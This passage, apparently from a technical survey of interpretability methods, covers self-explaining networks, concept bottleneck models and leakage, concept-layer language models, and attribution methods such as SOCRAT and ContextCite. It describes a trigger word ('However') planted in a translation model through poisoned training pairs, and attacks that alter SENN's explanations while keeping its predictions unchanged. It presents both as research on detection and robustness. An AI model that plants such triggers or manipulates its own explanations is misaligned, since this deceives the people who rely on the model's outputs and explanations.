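To preserve information, they train h as the first half of an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks where the first compresses the input into a few numbers and the second reconstructs the input from them. Reconstruction errors add to the training loss. To limit overlap, they add a sparsity penalty, which encourages the model to use only a few concepts for each input. To give each concept a meaning, they show the training examples with the highest values for it, called *prototypes*.

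In a model that recognises handwritten digits, the prototypes of one concept were mostly 7s, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola interpret that concept as a diagonal stroke. In a model that classifies small colour photographs, the concepts mostly corresponded to dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. That model misclassified a deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

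Training doesn't check these interpretations. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse use of concepts, and a person names them afterwards. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, an undated review by a student who rebuilt the model with Hussain, Hoenes and Bardarov, criticises the choice of the highest-valued examples as prototypes. It calls this choice arbitrary, since the lowest-valued examples might suggest a different name for the same concept. Sparsity also doesn't prevent a concept from mixing two features, such as the thickness and roundness of a digit. The students tried an autoencoder designed to separate such features, and displayed each concept by varying its value and reconstructing the image. This made the concepts easier to understand, but they still overlapped.

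### Accuracy, stability and deletion

SENN's self-explaining design reduced its accuracy only slightly on simple tasks. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, it classified 99.11% of the test images correctly without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tried. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 78.56% accuracy, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider typical for a model of that size.

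The third dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The task was to predict the program's risk score, not whether the defendant reoffended. SENN reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression, the standard linear model for classification. The concepts were the raw features, such as the number of prior offences, so their meaning was already clear.

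The student team obtained similar accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS, but their version's accuracy fell much more as the penalty grew. They also struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared SENN's stability with that of LIME and of SHAP, another post-hoc method that scores features by querying a model with altered inputs. For each test input x, they searched the neighbourhood for the input x′ that made this ratio as large as possible:

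(change in explanation) / (change in concepts).

For LIME and SHAP, the denominator was the change in the raw input. A high ratio means some small change to the input produces a very different explanation. SENN had much lower ratios than the other methods on every dataset. In one demonstration, random noise changed a digit classifier's confidence by no more than 0.0001, yet the post-hoc explanations changed visibly.

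The search for worst cases did not favour SENN, because it could follow SENN's gradients directly to the worst nearby input but was limited to 40 evaluations for LIME. However, the ratios are not fully comparable, because a unit of change in a learned concept differs from a unit of change in a pixel. More importantly, the numerator for SENN included only changes in the coefficients and ignored changes in the concept values, which are also part of the explanation.

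In a deletion test, the researchers removed one feature at a time, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated these drops with the scores. They report that SENN did better than LIME and SHAP on several small tabular datasets. But they removed a feature from SENN by setting its coefficient to zero, which subtracts exactly θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) from the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged. Changing the input itself could also alter all the other coefficients, so SENN's good result partly reflects its additive form.

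### An attack on the concepts

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) showed in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* that the gap in the stability measure matters, by altering images so that SENN's explanation changed while its prediction stayed the same. They started with an image of a 9 and chose an image of a 2 as the target. An algorithm then adjusted each pixel of the 9, within a fixed limit, to bring the image's concept values as close as possible to those of the 2, with a penalty for any change in the predicted class.

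The altered image still looked like a 9, and SENN still classified it as one, but its concept values now resembled those of a 2. The coefficients hardly changed. The classification could stay the same because different concept values can produce the same weighted total. With coefficients of 2 and 1, for example, values of 3 and 1 give 7, and so do values of 1 and 5.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack across the test set. Measured by concept values, an altered image was typically closer to an image of a different digit than an unaltered image was to its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

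They attribute the weakness to the definition of SENN, which limits how fast the coefficients change relative to the concepts but not how fast the concepts change relative to the input. The weakness is clearer in PrototypeDL, a model Li and colleagues introduced in 2018. It classifies a digit by its distances to learned prototypes and uses constant coefficients, so its instability score is zero, the best possible. Yet after an attack on one image of a 2, the nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, while the nearest 2 was 1.12 away. PrototypeDL still classified the image as a 2.

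Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not appear to have published a reply, although Alvarez-Melis shared code with the attackers. Zheng and colleagues proposed training on attacked examples and limiting how fast the concepts can change. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) develops the first remedy for SENN and for models with human-labelled concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes attacks that leave the predicted class unchanged but delete a concept from the explanation, insert one, or do both. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) tests a penalty on unstable concepts, similar to the second remedy, and reports large gains in robustness with little loss of accuracy. However, robustness is still not a standard design goal. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026)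 notes that recent extensions have made concept models more scalable and adaptable without explicitly addressing robustness.

### Concepts that people choose in advance

SENN learns its concepts before people name them. In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, people choose the concepts first and label the training data with them. One part of the model then learns to predict the concepts from the input, and another predicts the final answer from the concepts alone. A model for diagnosing Parkinson's disease might estimate from motion-sensor data whether a patient's tremors have increased, then use that estimate in its diagnosis. A doctor who disagrees with the estimate can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

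The labels give each concept a definite meaning, but the model's score for a concept can contain more information than the label does, a problem called *leakage*. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. They then trained a model to predict whether a digit was odd or even from only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Since the true answer to both was always no, the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

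The concept scores were probabilities that varied with the shape of the digit, even though every digit had the same label. A 9 might get a slightly higher score for "is a 4" than a 0, because it looks more like a 4. The second part of the model learned to use these small differences. The first part had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so the leakage did not come from training the two parts together. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that a useful tremor score would therefore not prove that tremors are related to the disease.

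In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.999. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached 0.875, the highest AUC possible from those two alone. The model's scores for the two labelled concepts also carried information about the third. Adding an extra unlabelled concept did not fix this, because it did not reliably capture the missing information. Making the concept scores uncorrelated did not stop the leakage either, since uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

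Rounding the concept scores to yes or no helps limit the extra information they carry. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes datasets whose concepts carry no information about the answer. Models that used probabilities still predicted the answer accurately, but rounding lowered their accuracy to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

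Later work measures leakage by *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes one score for the extra information concepts contain about the final answer and another for the extra information they contain about each other. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) draws the same distinction, but points out that forcing a model to rely on the bottleneck alone can greatly reduce its accuracy. When the chosen concepts are incomplete, the model may need leakage to remain useful.

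Leakage can make an explanation misleading without making its arithmetic wrong. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a "sports" score that also contains information about gender. The explanation can correctly state how much that score contributed, but the name describes only part of what the score represents. They therefore treat the accuracy of the numbers and the accuracy of the names as separate kinds of faithfulness.

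### Language models with concept layers

Labelling thousands of concepts by hand would be too expensive for large text datasets. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, automated the process. They asked ChatGPT to list concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews, and used a separate language model to score how closely each text matched each concept. They then trained a concept layer on top of RoBERTa, an existing language model, to reproduce those scores, and a linear layer to predict the class. The table shows the percentage of test texts that each version classified correctly:

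| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | Concept model, original scores | Concept model, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| News topics (AGnews) | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

The correction almost eliminates the loss in accuracy, but it relies on the training labels. For each training text, it sets the score of every concept from the wrong classes to zero. If a negative review praises the food, the correction therefore marks the praise as absent. This adds class information to the concept scores, much as leakage does. The original scores avoid this but lower accuracy by between one and five percentage points.

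The design allows users to remove a concept. When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced", 2,726 predictions on Yelp reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price.

Generating text is harder because no short list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added unlabelled units alongside the concepts and trained those units not to contain information about the concepts. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower the better another language model can predict the text. With Llama-3-8B as the base, the concept model's perplexity was 13.0 on Yelp reviews, against 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned version, and 18.3 against 12.5 on news. On encyclopedia text, its perplexity was slightly lower than the ordinary version's. Sun and colleagues regard these differences as minor, since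 broken text can score around 500.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such drawbacks to the bottleneck, which may discard useful information that the chosen concepts do not cover. Newer designs loosen the bottleneck. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes a method for inserting concepts into an existing language model at any depth. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a method that learns unnamed concepts at several depths instead of starting from a fixed list.

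The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues trained it from scratch with more than 33,000 named concepts, which an automated system had assigned to passages in the training text. The model's score for each possible output word is the exact sum of three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

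In the first part, each concept's contribution to a word is its strength in the current text multiplied by a fixed weight for that word. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one word.

Madsen and colleagues considered removing the remainder to force everything through the concepts, but kept it because the model performed much worse without it. They report that after the main training, concepts account for about 88% of the size of the contributions. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so a person could read a smaller share.

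Steerling's training was also designed to limit leakage. For most of the training, the process often replaced the model's own concept scores with the assigned labels, which contain no hidden information. It phased out these replacements in the final stages because labels are not available when people use the model. From then on, training adjusted the model's own scores directly to improve word prediction, which Madsen and colleagues themselves identify as a cause of leakage.

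On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%. Six older open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, but they had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After training to follow instructions, Steerling scored 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, against 51.7% to 55.4% for the three strongest models in that comparison. The models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text, so these gaps cannot be attributed to the concept layer alone. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the layer. They concluded that it reduces performance slightly and that the reduction does not grow with scale.

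If the explanation correctly describes how Steerling uses its concepts, strengthening a concept should change the text accordingly. At first this often failed, and for about a third of the concepts tested it did not work at any strength. Extra training on such interventions raised the score from 1.02 to 1.15, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Describing the concept in the prompt had already scored 1.16 before this training.

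An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), tested a more practical use of Steerling's concept scores by overwriting them to correct errors. It also tried other methods on an ordinary language model, and concluded that such methods could not correct the models' errors. The study appeared five months before the paper by Madsen and colleagues, so it may have used a version of Steerling without the extra training.

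## How are causally related groups of input and output words found?

A rationale or a set of weighted concepts explains a single prediction, such as a star rating, but a translation consists of many predictions, and each word can have different causes. Highlighting the important words of an English sentence would not show which of them led to the German verb and which to the noun. In the SOCRAT paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore look for explanations that grow with the length of the text but divide into input-output groups, each small enough to understand on its own.

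The selector and predictor of a rationale model are hard to extend to this task. Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, point out that every output word would need its own rationale, while a sequence model reuses its internal representation of each word for all later predictions. That representation contains information from other words, including words outside the rationale. Computing separate representations for every prediction would prevent this, but for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the computation would grow with the cube of the text's length.

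SOCRAT, short for "structured-output causal rationalizer", avoids the problem by leaving the model unchanged. It feeds the model many variations of a sentence, records the outputs, estimates how much each input word influenced each output word, and divides the words into groups. Whether the links between words can be called causal depends on assumptions about those variations.

Translation researchers already had alignment systems, which use large collections of translated sentences to learn which words generally correspond between two languages. SOCRAT instead describes what one translator did with one sentence, including any mistakes it made.

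### Writing variations of a sentence

The variations should be similar in meaning to the original but differ in some words. SOCRAT produces them with a *variational autoencoder*, a variant of the kind of network that learns SENN's concepts. The researchers trained it in advance on ordinary sentences. Its encoder turns a sentence into a list of 400 numbers and a spread for each number. The program draws random points around that list, and the decoder turns each point back into a sentence. Training encourages nearby points to produce similar sentences. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola expect an ordinary autoencoder would fail because a small change in the numbers could change the whole sentence.

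A scaling factor sets how far from the original the program draws its points. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", small values gave sentences such as "Students said they looked forward to his history", while large values gave "Transition said they looked around the sense". More distant sentences vary more words, which helps to separate each word's effect. But nonsense is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike the translator's training data, and the translator may handle it differently from normal English.

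The black box then translates every variation. SOCRAT needs only the resulting text, so the translator can be a commercial service or even a person.

### Estimating the influence of each word

For every word in the original output, SOCRAT fits a separate logistic regression, which predicts whether output word j will appear in the new output from which of the original input words are still present:

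P(output word j appears) = σ(θ₁ⱼφ₁ + θ₂ⱼφ₂ + … + θₙⱼφₙ).

Here φᵢ is 1 if input word i is in the variation and 0 if it is missing, and θᵢⱼ is the estimated influence of input word i on output word j. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns any number into a probability. An influence of 4 means that including the input word multiplies the odds of the output word by e⁴, or about 55, while an influence of 0.3 multiplies them by about 1.35.

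The regression considers all the input words at once, so it can separate the effects of words that tend to disappear together, as long as some variations keep one word without the other. A simpler method, counting how often each input word and each output word appear together, can mislead in such cases. If most variations without "black" also lack "dog", then "black" and the German "Hund" will seem connected, even if only "dog" matters.

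The regression is *Bayesian*, which means it starts from a range of plausible influences and narrows that range as evidence accumulates. It returns an estimate with an interval around it. If a word appears in almost every variation, there is little evidence of what happens without it, so the interval stays wide.

The regression uses only whether each original word is still present. It doesn't account for word order or new words, so replacing "class" with "history" counts the same as deleting "class". If "history" needs a different German article, the regression attributes the change in article to the absence of "class".

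### Cutting the graph into groups

The influences form a graph in which a weighted link joins each input word to each output word. Even a short sentence has too many links to read, so SOCRAT divides the words into groups that make the total weight of the links between groups as small as possible.

Suppose a translator turns "black dog" into "schwarzer Hund", with these made-up influences:

| | schwarzer | Hund |
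|---|---|---|
| black | 4 | 0.3 |
| dog | 0.5 | 5 |

The link from "dog" to "schwarzer" could be genuine, because the ending of a German adjective depends on the gender of the noun. If each group must contain one word from each language, there are two possible groupings. Putting "black" with "schwarzer" and "dog" with "Hund" cuts the two weak links, for a total of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The opposite grouping cuts the two strong links, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9. SOCRAT chooses the first grouping because its total is lower.

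Without restrictions on the groups, the best solution would put all the words into one group and cut nothing. The user therefore sets the number of groups and limits their size, so the number of groups is not a finding about the translator. Longer sentences have too many possible groupings to check one by one, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use an optimisation program and accept solutions that are very close to the best.

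The uncertainty intervals matter when two groupings have similar totals. Suppose that the first grouping would cut two links with influences of 1.0 ± 0.1 each, and the second would cut links of 0.9 ± 1.5 and 0.8 ± 0.1. Going by the estimates alone, the second grouping is better, with a total of 1.7 against 2.0. But the link of 0.9 might really be as strong as 2.4. SOCRAT minimises a worst-case total:

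worst-case total = sum of the cut influences + the Γ largest uncertainties among them.

The user chooses Γ. With Γ = 0, the program ignores uncertainty. With Γ = 1, it sets one cut link to the highest strength in its interval, and the totals become 2.1 for the first grouping and 3.2 for the second. The program now chooses the first grouping, which avoids cutting a link that could be strong, given the data. In the "black dog" example, only a very large uncertainty could reverse the result.

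Finally, SOCRAT ranks the groups by the total weight of the links connecting each one to the rest of the graph. Groups with a lower total rank higher, since they make sense on their own. The ranking formula leaves out the links inside a group, so a group of words with little connection to anything could rank above one whose members strongly influence each other.

### Two tests with known answers

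Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran five sets of experiments, and in two of them they knew what SOCRAT ought to find. The first used a dictionary of about 130,000 English words and their pronunciations as the black box. The input was a spelling, such as "vowels", and the output was a list of sounds, "V AW1 AH0 L Z". They used dictionary words within two letter changes of the original as variations, instead of using an autoencoder.

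The researchers marked by hand which letters correspond to which sounds in 100 random dictionary entries. They then compared SOCRAT with an established alignment system by *alignment error rate*, which counts both missing and incorrect links. The version of SOCRAT that used uncertainty intervals had an error rate about ten percentage points higher than that of the alignment system trained on the full dictionary. This is a good result for a method that had only a few similar words for each entry and was not designed to match individual letters and sounds. But the hand-marked links describe English spelling, while the black box simply looked up whole words. The test therefore shows that SOCRAT can recover a regular pattern in inputs and outputs, but not that it can recover the steps of a computation.

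For the second test, the researchers planted a fault in a translation model. They collected about 6,000 French sentences that use the informal "tu" for "you" and added "However" to the start of each English counterpart. They then trained an English-French translator on these pairs, mixed with a million others whose English side did not contain "However". The model translated "However, you might think this is good" using the informal "Tu peux penser" ("you may think").

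Using 50 variations, SOCRAT found a strong link from "However" to "Tu" and "peux", but not between "you" and a second "tu" later in the sentence. When the researchers removed "However" from the input, the translator switched to the formal register. This is the most direct confirmation in the paper, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. But the paper illustrates the test with a single explanation, so it doesn't show how often SOCRAT finds planted links or reports false ones.

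### Three experiments judged by eye

The other experiments had no answer key. In one, SOCRAT explained the English-German translations of three black boxes: Microsoft's Azure service, a neural translation model, and a native German speaker. Each translated 100 variations of every sentence. The three translated "Students said they looked forward to his class" differently, but SOCRAT grouped the words in mostly similar ways, around the two phrases of the sentence. The group containing the subject ranked highest for all three.

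The influences were stronger for the human translator. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that the person translated more consistently because they had all the variations together, while the programs treated each sentence separately. For the neural model, the researchers could also compare SOCRAT's groups with the attention weights. The two were similar in the sentence they examined, although SOCRAT found weaker links for small words such as "to" and "for". This agreement is encouraging but limited, since attention weights are an unreliable guide to what a model uses.

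In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a weak dialogue system on 14 million pairs of lines from films. It mostly gave short, repetitive replies, but some seemed sensible, such as "I don't know" in reply to "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" Using 50 variations of the question, SOCRAT found that only "What" and "you" had much influence on this reply. The researchers concluded that the system had probably memorised a connection between question words and stock replies. The attention weights also pointed to "What" and "you".

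The last experiment tested Azure's English-French translations for gender bias. The service tended to use masculine forms for doctors, professors, and smart or talented people, and feminine forms for charming or compassionate people who were dancers or nurses. SOCRAT found strong links from "charming" to "danseuse" (a female dancer) and from "doctor" to "ce" (the masculine "this"). A plural sentence that did not require a choice of gender had much weaker links between distant words.

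Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that grammar does not explain the strength of these links. Their claim is more convincing for "charming" than for "doctor". The translation used "médecin", traditionally a masculine noun, and French requires "this" to agree with its noun, so a link from "doctor" to "ce" could reflect ordinary grammar. The link from "charming" to "danseuse" is better evidence of a stereotype, and replacing the adjective in otherwise identical sentences would test that link directly.

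### Replies without matching words

Translation suits SOCRAT because most input words have a counterpart in the output, which is often not the case in conversation. *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of answering "How are you today?" with "Good. Thank you for asking." No word in the question translates as "good", although "how are you" clearly prompts it. Many other replies would be suitable, so a small change to the question might produce an entirely different one. SOCRAT's record of which original output words survive would then contain little information.

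The LERG method keeps the reply fixed and measures how its probability changes when the question changes. One version adds a part of the question to random selections of the other parts and calculates the average change in the log-probability of each part of the reply. This gives a score for every pair of question part and reply part. LERG improved on other widely used methods by 4.4% to 12.8% in automatic tests and a user study.

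Unlike SOCRAT, LERG needs the model's probabilities. It also explains a reply written by a person, so the result does not depend on which of many possible replies the model produces. Its scores therefore show what makes the model assign a high probability to a given reply, even if the model would never have produced it.

### The smallest set of earlier words

Vafa and colleagues address a narrower question by looking for the smallest set of earlier words that is enough for a model to predict the same next word. When the language model GPT-2 continues "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the" with "constitutionality", the set they find is "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the".

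As with the rationales of Lei and colleagues, the aim is a short and sufficient selection. However, Vafa and colleagues search for a separate selection for each word after the model is finished, and require it to give exactly the same prediction as the full text. Checking every possible selection would take far too long, so they build one up:

1. Start with the word immediately before the prediction, which the model always needs.
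2. Try adding each remaining word, and keep the one that most increases the probability of the original prediction.
3. Stop when the original prediction becomes the most likely word.

In one illustration, a model has to predict "bark" and the selection so far is "dogs". Adding "The" gives "bark" a probability of 0.04, "hungry" gives 0.13 and "loud" gives 0.41, so the method adds "loud". Choosing the best word at each step does not guarantee the smallest selection. On 40 examples where a full search was feasible, the selections were on average 1.2 times the minimum length.

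Language models learn from complete text, so they can predict badly when words are missing. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 only the word "the", marked as coming from a later position in a sentence, and its top prediction for the next word was another "the". A proper prediction from incomplete text would average over everything the missing words might have been, but that is impractical to compute when many words are missing.

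They instead trained GPT-2 further on texts with random words removed. Half of the time the model received the full text, and otherwise it received a random number of randomly chosen words from it. This training took 15 hours on a single graphics processor and eliminated the repeated "the" without reducing the model's accuracy on complete text. But the explanations now describe the retrained model, which may rely on different words than the original did.

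To test the method, they wrote prompts with an irrelevant sentence in the middle. In one, a traveller lands in Japan, mentions a nightmare about their grandmother, and says they are staying in the capital, and GPT-2 completes the prompt with "Tokyo". They used only cases where GPT-2 gave the same answer without the irrelevant sentence. For comparison, they ranked words by attention weights or gradients and added them in that order until the prediction matched. All the methods in the table used the retrained model.

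| Method | Average length | Length relative to minimum | Selections free of the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step search | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 13% |
| Gradient size | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6% |

Nearly all selections from every method included the crucial word, such as "Japan". The step-by-step search was much better at leaving out irrelevant words, but more than half of its selections still contained some. On the original GPT-2, its selections were almost twice as long, at 13.1 words, and only 30% avoided the irrelevant sentence. The extra training therefore helped, although it is not essential to the method.

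Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on German-English translation by joining two unrelated sentences and their translations. An explanation of a word in one translation should not include words from the other pair. Their selections contained 0.12 wrong source words on average, against 0.40 for the best alternative, although slightly more of their selections contained at least one (9% against 6%). They also compared the selections with 500 hand-aligned sentence pairs. The alignment error rate was 0.78, where 0 is perfect, and the alternatives scored between 0.82 and 0.90. Some disagreement is expected, because a model may need surrounding words to choose a translation even when those words don't correspond to it.

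The step-by-step search is faster than SOCRAT, which Vafa and colleagues say takes a lot of computation because it fits new models for each input. But the search explains one output word at a time instead of producing groups, and if either of two words is enough for the prediction, it may include only one of them.

### Tracing the output of large language models

Most recent methods score parts of the prompt instead of forming groups. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a common approach that resembles SOCRAT's regression step. It randomly deletes sentences from the documents a model receives, measures the probability of the model's original response each time, and fits a weighted sum that predicts this probability from the remaining sentences. Users can select any statement in the response to be explained. Since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences,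 the method favours solutions with many zero weights and needs few trials. In one example, it used 32 trials for a text of 98 sentences.

This is different from finding a citation that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, there may be no sentence that supports its claim, but ContextCite should still identify the sentence it misread.

*ContextCite* requires new trials for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) runs trials only on a training set, and uses them to learn how well each part of the model's attention mechanism predicts the effect of deleting text. It can then explain new responses without deleting anything, with accuracy similar to that of *ContextCite*. The method needs access to the model's attention weights, so it no longer treats the model as a black box.

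Weighted sums rely on the linearity assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. *XPrompt* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient" as an example where this assumption fails, because "doctor" and "patient" each suggest the other. According to the paper, deleting one word at a time would make "his" seem the most important. The method instead searches for a fixed number of words whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original output. It starts with the words that have the largest gradients, then repeatedly tries swapping a word in the set for one outside it and keeps any swap that lowers the probability further.

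Deletion also creates the incomplete inputs that caused trouble for GPT-2. *Noiser* (2025) adds a limited amount of noise to the input instead of removing words. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over the words that could have stood in the same place, which is feasible when only one word is missing. Their score is

log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with the word unknown)].

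Suppose the response has a probability of 0.6 when the word is "beer" and 0.1 when it is "soup", and the rest of the prompt makes the two words equally likely. If the word is unknown, the response has the average probability, 0.35, so "beer" scores log(0.6/0.35) ≈ 0.54. Averaging over possible words avoids leaving gaps in the text, but a word that the rest of the prompt makes almost certain will score close to zero even if the model relies on it.

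### When the output becomes an input

A language model uses each word it generates as input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates how this affects attribution with the translation of "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help the model predict "noir" because they indicate that an adjective should follow, but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". Attributing "noir" to either source is correct, because the two attributions answer different questions.

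Nguyen tested the effect of letting the model's own earlier words receive credit, using 120 factual questions and a method that adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one. Those words got 29% of the total credit, the question got 25%, and general instructions and formatting got the rest. Nguyen warns against concluding from such a result that the prompt mattered little, and calls this inference the *self-attribution fallacy*. Excluding the generated words replaced about half of the prompt's five highest-scoring parts.

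SOCRAT assigns credit only to input words, but the black box produces a new output for every variation of the input. SOCRAT's estimates can therefore include indirect effects. For example, changing the subject may alter an early output word, which then alters a later one. LERG and ContextCite keep the output fixed, so they miss effects that pass through earlier output words.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover these indirect effects when a model writes out its reasoning. Their method, CAGE, scores how much the prompt and all earlier output influence each new part of the output, then adds up the influence from every path. Suppose 90% of the influence on an intermediate step comes from prompt sentence A and 10% from sentence B. Of the influence on the answer, 70% comes from that step, 10% directly from A and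 20% directly from B. If we count only direct influence, B seems twice as important as A. Including the influence through the intermediate step gives A a total of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and B a total of 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

They tested CAGE on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added, using four models and five ways of scoring direct influence. CAGE spread credit more evenly across the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons. This measure assumes that a good explanation credits every relevant sentence about equally, but a model need not rely on them equally. CAGE also did better in every deletion test they report for these problems. To make the paths add up, it sets negative influences to zero, so it cannot show that a sentence made an answer less likely.

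Two newer methods are closer to SOCRAT in other ways. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) also treats the model as a black box, changes words in the prompt, and compares the new outputs with the original. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to measure how each input word affects the model's probabilities for all possible next words. When a small Llama model translated Dante, its prediction of "world" depended mainly on the Italian equivalent, "mondo". For a phrase with no word-for-word translation, each predicted word depended on several Italian words together. These resemble SOCRAT's word and phrase groups, but the researchers identified them by looking at the scores. In deletion tests on two datasets and six models, their methods beat earlier gradient methods in 10 of 12 cases.

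## In what sense are these links causal?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe SOCRAT's groups as tokens that are "causally related under the black-box model". The last four words restrict the claim to the model's behavior, such as which English words led a translator to write "danseuse". Good evidence about a model's behavior can be worthless for learning what in the world causes the thing it predicts, such as a disease or a customer's rating.

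Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, describe a model that estimates the risk of a stroke from age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. For one person it estimates 15%, and LIME gives profession a weight of +0.2. Even if 15% is the true probability, they argue, it would be foolish to use the weights to plan a healthier life, because changing profession may also change how much the person exercises, and the model may rely on a feature that is only correlated with a real cause. They also discuss a bank that tells a rejected applicant that a higher salary and two pets would have secured the loan. This could be true of the bank's model, but buying pets would not make the applicant more likely to repay.

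Researchers can test claims about the model because they can run it on any input they choose. Tull and colleagues count this as an intervention, and it requires no knowledge of how the inputs arise in the world. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed "However" and their translator switched to formal French, they showed that the word affected the translation. Claims about the world are harder to test, because data record only which things occur together. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) stresses that a causal diagram can fit the statistical pattern in a dataset without showing the true causes.

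### Necessary and sufficient words

In the simplest sense, a word causes an output if the output would have been different without it. This *but-for* test works well when one word determines the output, but words can also act in combination.

Suppose a classifier marks a review as negative depending on which of the words "not" and "bad" it contains. The table shows its output under three rules, where 1 means negative. The "exactly one" rule roughly matches English usage, where "not bad" is mild praise.

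| "not" | "bad" | Exactly one | At least one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| present | absent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| absent | present | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| present | present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Average effect of each word* | | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the "at least one" rule, a review with both words is negative, and it stays negative if we delete either one. Neither word therefore counts as a cause under the but-for test, although the classifier uses nothing else. Each word is *sufficient* for the output, but neither is *necessary*. Under the "both" rule, each word is necessary but neither is sufficient.

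Halpern and Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* handles such cases by allowing a cause to consist of several parts. In the version that Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use, a set of input values caused an output if three conditions hold:

1. The input had those values, and the output occurred.
2. Changing those values would have changed the output, perhaps while some other variables stayed fixed at their actual values.
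3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

When a review contains both words under the "at least one" rule, the cause is the pair. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, argue that both inputs matter in such a case, and they measure how much each matters by its *degree of responsibility*. This is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before this one becomes decisive. Here "not" makes a difference only if "bad" is removed, and vice versa, so each word has a responsibility of 1/2. If the review contained "bad" but not the other word, the responsibility of "bad" would be 1.

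A word's average effect is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. Under the "at least one" rule, this effect was 0.5, although deletion missed the causes. The "exactly one" rule causes the opposite problem. If each word appears in half of the reviews, independently of the other, then half of the reviews with "not" are negative, and so are half of those without it. The same is true of "bad", so both words have an average effect of zero. Yet deleting either word from a review that contains it always changes the output.

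Researchers who infer causes from data usually assume that real effects do not cancel out in this way. They call this assumption "faithfulness", but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation.

### What a weighted sum can recover

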